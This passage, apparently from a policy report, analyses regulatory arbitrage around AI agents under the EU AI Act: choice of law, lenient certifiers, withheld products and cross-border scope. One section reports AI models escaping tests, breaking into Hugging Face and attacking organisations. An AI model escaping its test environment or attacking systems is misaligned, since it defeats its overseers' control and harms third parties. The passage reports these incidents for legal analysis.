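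The nurses would notice the difference only if they won a claim. Even without an AI exclusion, a general liability policy might not pay for their lost wages, because nobody was injured and nothing was damaged, but a specialist policy that covers an agent's wrongful actions might. The €200,000 they lost is a small fraction of a $50 million limit, but it could be more than a recruitment agency with a dozen staff can pay itself.

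## Regulatory arbitrage: choosing the law, the certifier and the market

The Canadian provider can choose which law governs its contracts, who audits it and where it sells. Using those choices to come under a weaker rule while its agent does the same work is regulatory arbitrage. The provider may also fall outside some laws before it sells anything, because they exempt products still in testing.

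Many of these choices are innocent. Companies pick New York law because its courts are predictable, and a cheaper auditor may be more efficient. Companies seldom publish their reasons, so most of the evidence is about what they did and who had less protection afterwards.

### Choosing a lenient law or court

German judges check whether standard terms are fair even when both sides are businesses, and they often strike down clauses that limit liability. Some German companies therefore write their contracts under Swiss law, which is more tolerant, and send disputes to arbitration. The arbitration clause matters because a German court would still apply the German rules if the deal were otherwise entirely German, while an arbitrator normally respects the parties' choice of law.

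An AI vendor could do the same. Suppose a Munich company rents an agent to a Hamburg recruitment firm and caps its liability at €24,000. Under German law, a judge might well strike out the cap if the vendor had broken one of its main duties. Under Swiss law, an arbitrator would probably uphold it unless the vendor had been grossly negligent. Rejected applicants would keep any claims they had, but the Hamburg firm would bear losses above the cap that only the vendor could have prevented.

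This kind of choice can also change the law that companies avoid. In their 2025 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties promised to relax the review of standard terms between large companies, after business lawyers had complained for years that companies were choosing Swiss law instead.

Companies can sometimes choose their regulator too, as the technology firms with European headquarters in Ireland did under the GDPR. The AI Act leaves less room for this because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models wherever the provider is based, and the Dutch authorities can act against a recruitment tool used in the Netherlands.

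### Choosing a lenient standard or auditor

Mueller and Yoo welcome competition between standards bodies and compare it to a 1956 model by the economist Charles Tiebout. In the model, residents move to the town whose taxes and services suit them, which pushes towns to provide what residents want. Companies can likewise leave a standards body that serves them badly. But Tiebout's residents are affected by their own choice of town, while a provider's choice of a weak standard for testing its agent affects the nurses.

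Competition between certifiers can have a similar effect. Suppose 40 providers each pay a careful certifier €20,000 a year, and it fails ten of them. If those ten move to a rival that passes nearly everyone, the careful certifier loses €200,000 a year, and more if other clients leave because they fear failing too. It can avoid these losses by checking less thoroughly.

Research on other industries suggests that certifiers are more lenient when customers have more alternatives. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third large agency,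 Fitch, gained market share, ratings from the two established agencies rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Both findings are correlations, so other differences between markets could explain part of them.

A 2012 test by journalists came closer to the position of an AI provider. Reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an invented hip implant similar in design to one that had already harmed patients. They found a European certification body willing to approve it. Approval from any such body opened the whole EU market, so a manufacturer needed only one lenient certifier. The EU rewrote its medical device rules in 2017 and made the certifiers requalify.

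No study seems to have compared how strictly different certifiers apply ISO/IEC 42001, and certifiers don't normally publish how many applicants they turn away. The AI Act mostly avoids the problem of providers choosing a lenient certifier for recruitment tools, but only because it lets providers assess themselves.

### Leaving Europe out

A company can also keep a product out of a strict market or sell a different version there. This isn't arbitrage in the narrow sense, because the company gives up sales. If a company doesn't sell an agent in Europe, Europeans avoid the harm that buying it could cause, but the strict rule doesn't spread to other markets.

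Apple announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and said it would not release it on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple argues that it would have to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and act inside other apps without adequate safeguards. The Commission refused Apple's offer to build an intermediary program and introduce it over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He described Apple's plan as a request for an 18-month exemption.

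Apple still offered Siri AI to EU users on Macs and its headset, where the Digital Markets Act's platform duties don't apply. The AI Act covers assistants on both Macs and iPhones, so it does not appear to have kept Siri AI off iPhones.

Withholding a product can also be a bargaining move. Van Genabith (2026) reports in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman interprets Apple's delay of Siri AI in Europe as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission. By 13 October Apple's tone had softened, and it spoke of working "constructively" with the EU, according to Schwuchow (2026) in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. Apple also held the product back in China, as Chen (2026) notes in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*.

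Google's agent Gemini Spark can use a customer's saved passwords and logged-in accounts to arrange viewings or start a flight booking. In July 2026 Google extended it to more than 160 countries but left out the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria without giving a reason, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*. Subscribers in Europe pay the same prices for plans without the agent. The AI Act can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria.

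OpenAI restricted access to its "dots" agents by type of customer as well as by region. The agents, launched in September 2026, run continuously on their own cloud computers and connect to more than 4,000 applications. Individuals with Pro subscriptions in the EEA, Switzerland and Britain can't use them, but companies with Business Premium accounts can use them everywhere, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). Consumer law may be the reason, since consumers have stronger rights against unfair terms than businesses do, but the pattern doesn't prove it.

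These cases attract attention because they are exceptions. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that companies delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States, so the other 89% presumably arrived on time. The study linked the delays and blocks to data protection rules. The most prominent explanations for withholding models concern competition and privacy law, and none of these companies has said that it left Europe to avoid keeping logs or naming a responsible person.

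Changing legal terms is cheaper for a company than withholding a product. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral had published extra terms on each party's responsibilities under the AI Act. Mistral also uses one phrase, "Applicable Data Protection Law", to cover both European and Californian privacy law. A company can use that phrase in every country, but it gives each customer only the protection that already applies to them, which may be none in a country with no privacy statute.

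### Agents that escape from tests

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. In the summer of 2026, the Act's first major enforcement dispute centred on this exemption. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

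*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by September the Commission had asked more than 30 providers about their security, external testing and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

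A lawyer and a Commission official disagree about whether the Act applies when an AI agent escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service. The official, who was not named, said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both from the Euronews report.

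The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which seems to support the Commission. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission also told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with training. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment a product reaches the market.

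A formal investigation may soon test these arguments. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission could open proceedings in December or January and treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Timing may be another difficulty, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

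There is no sign that either company kept its agents in testing to avoid the Act, and every developer tests before release. But if the exemption covers escapes, a company could run a dangerous agent internally for months with fewer duties than it would have after selling it. The official's approach would close part of that gap, but it would not have helped Australia, because the Medicare break-in had no evident effect on the EU market.

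Other laws still apply to tests. A non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Harshvardhan Pandit, a co-author of *Terms of (Ab)Use*, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies have kept their promises in the EU's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. A private promise may therefore cover conduct that the statute arguably leaves out, though the Commission could still punish companies only under the statute.

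### The race to the bottom

Critics of arbitrage fear that it weakens the rules themselves, even for companies that never move. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies can switch between rules cheaply.
2. A stricter rule costs a company more than it earns.
3. Whoever writes or checks the rules gains when companies choose them and loses when companies leave.
4. The people whom the rules protect can't switch, or can't tell that the rules have weakened.

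If all four hold, one rule-maker relaxes its rules to attract companies, others follow to keep theirs, and everyone ends up with weaker rules than most would have chosen. The law professor William Cary made a famous version of this argument in 1974, accusing Delaware of attracting company registrations with laws that favoured managers over shareholders.

The first premise holds better for private rules than for statutes. The Canadian provider can change its certifier at the next renewal, but it can avoid the AI Act only by giving up its European customers.

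The second depends on whom the duty protects, because customers pay more readily to protect their own files than other people's job applications. Mueller and Yoo count on the threat of legislation to make up for customers' weaker willingness to pay to protect others. They cite research from 2000 by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, which found that American companies cut toxic emissions more in states where environmental groups had more members and new laws were therefore more likely.

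Certifiers fit the third premise because their income comes from fees. Governments fit it less well. CEPA reports that Britain, Japan and South Korea have all narrowed or held back their rules for large technology platforms. Britain accepted non-binding commitments from Apple and Google instead of imposing remedies. CEPA attributes the retreat to worries about growth and to pressure from Washington, which believes such rules discriminate against American companies. Governments may therefore loosen rules to protect their trade, even if no company threatens to leave. These are competition rules, but AI laws face the same pressures.

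The nurses satisfy the fourth premise completely, because they don't choose the agency's software and would have no way of knowing that its certifier was lenient.

### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel found the opposite pattern in *Trading Up* (1995), a study of trade and consumer and environmental protection, and called it the California effect. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than other states. Carmakers wanted to sell there, so they built cars that met the limits. Congress also allowed other states to adopt California's rules instead of the federal ones, and New York and Massachusetts did so in the early 1990s.

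Companies that already met a strict rule also had a reason to support it elsewhere. In the 1980s German carmakers, which fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, supported strict European limits. French and Italian makers, which sold mostly small cars at home, resisted them. Bradford's Brussels effect applies Vogel's idea to the EU.

Strict rules spread in this way if the strict market is too valuable to leave, compliance costs little compared with the sales at stake, and companies that already comply gain when their rivals must comply too. It also helps if an importing country can check compliance by examining the product. For example, a customs officer can test a car's exhaust but can't tell from the car how the factory treats its workers.

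An AI agent's built-in features can spread in this way more easily than the human checks around it. But software is easier to withhold from a market than cars are. A carmaker that abandons California loses its dealers and may take years to return, while Apple can keep Siri AI off European phones for a year and then add it with an update. A software company therefore loses less by waiting, which weakens its incentive to comply everywhere from the start.

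Private rules can also spread stricter standards, as ISO 14001 did among exporters. Recruitment agencies in Europe could do the same for AI agents if they cared enough about the result to refuse a cheaper supplier.

### How well the defences work

*Rules that follow the place of use.* Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU, deployers located there (wherever the server is), and foreign companies whose systems' output is used there. According to a recital, the last rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. If the Dutch agency hires a Toronto firm to run the agent and send back a shortlist, the Toronto firm falls under the Act even though it never sold software in Europe.

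This works well against moving a server or an office abroad, but less well against splitting up the work. Suppose the Dutch agency sets up a Kenyan subsidiary that runs the agent, rejects forty nurses and sends the names of the other sixty to Rotterdam. The shortlist is output that people use in the EU, but the subsidiary could argue that the rejections stayed in Kenya. The nurses' lawyers would answer that choosing sixty people means rejecting the other forty, and a court would have to decide whether the shortlist and the rejections can be separated.

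Article 2 also has a gap for exports. If a Dutch company builds an agent and sells it only to hospitals in Kenya, and nobody uses the results in the EU, the Act's duties on providers don't apply. A European regulator may also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no property in Europe, though it can keep the product off the EU market.

The Brussels Times contributor thinks this broad scope makes it hard for global firms to "ignore Europe". Google and OpenAI sell too much in Europe to ignore it, but they can still choose which agents to sell there.

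A buyer or a law can accept certificates only from accredited certifiers, meaning those that an outside body has vetted. This shuts out certificate mills, but companies may then look for a lenient accreditation body. The EU has dealt with that problem since 2008 by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, forbidding those bodies to compete with one another, and generally requiring certifiers to use the one in their own country. Accredited certifiers still compete for clients, however, and the fire at Ali Enterprises followed an audit by one of them. Auditors' work therefore still needs to be checked, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

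A supplier can't shop for an easier standard if its main customer requires a particular one, as Ford and General Motors did with ISO 14001. Buyers can also choose and pay the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

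For AI agents, a group of hospitals or recruitment agencies would name a standard, hire the testers and share the results. A small agency can't do this alone, and even a large buyer will probably test first for harm to itself. Public hospitals have more reason to test for harm to applicants too, since they answer to voters and courts for how they hire.

### Whether private rules widen the choice

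Private rules give companies more options, but they widen arbitrage only if choosing one lets a company escape a stricter rule. The Nairobi hospital has no AI statute to escape. If its Canadian provider gets the weakest certificate available, the hospital's legal duties stay the same. The danger is that the hospital trusts the certificate and skips checks it would otherwise have made.

In the Netherlands, the AI Act will apply whichever certificate the provider buys. Companies get legal credit for following harmonised standards, which are privately written, but the Commission requests and accepts those standards, so a company can't get the same credit by choosing a weaker one. California's new law gives companies more choice, because they can pick among the verification bodies that the state approves and then use the result in court. If one of those bodies passes almost everyone, companies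 will have a reason to choose it, and only the state agency can stop this, by withdrawing its approval.

Contracts leave the most room for regulatory arbitrage. The EU's standard data-transfer clauses set a common floor because companies that use them can't change the wording and need a legal basis to move the data. Contracts for AI agents have no compulsory text, so each vendor can start from its own terms, preferred law and liability cap. A model contract that public buyers refused to alter would set a floor for vendors that wanted their business, but vendors that sold only to private customers could still offer whatever terms those customers accepted.
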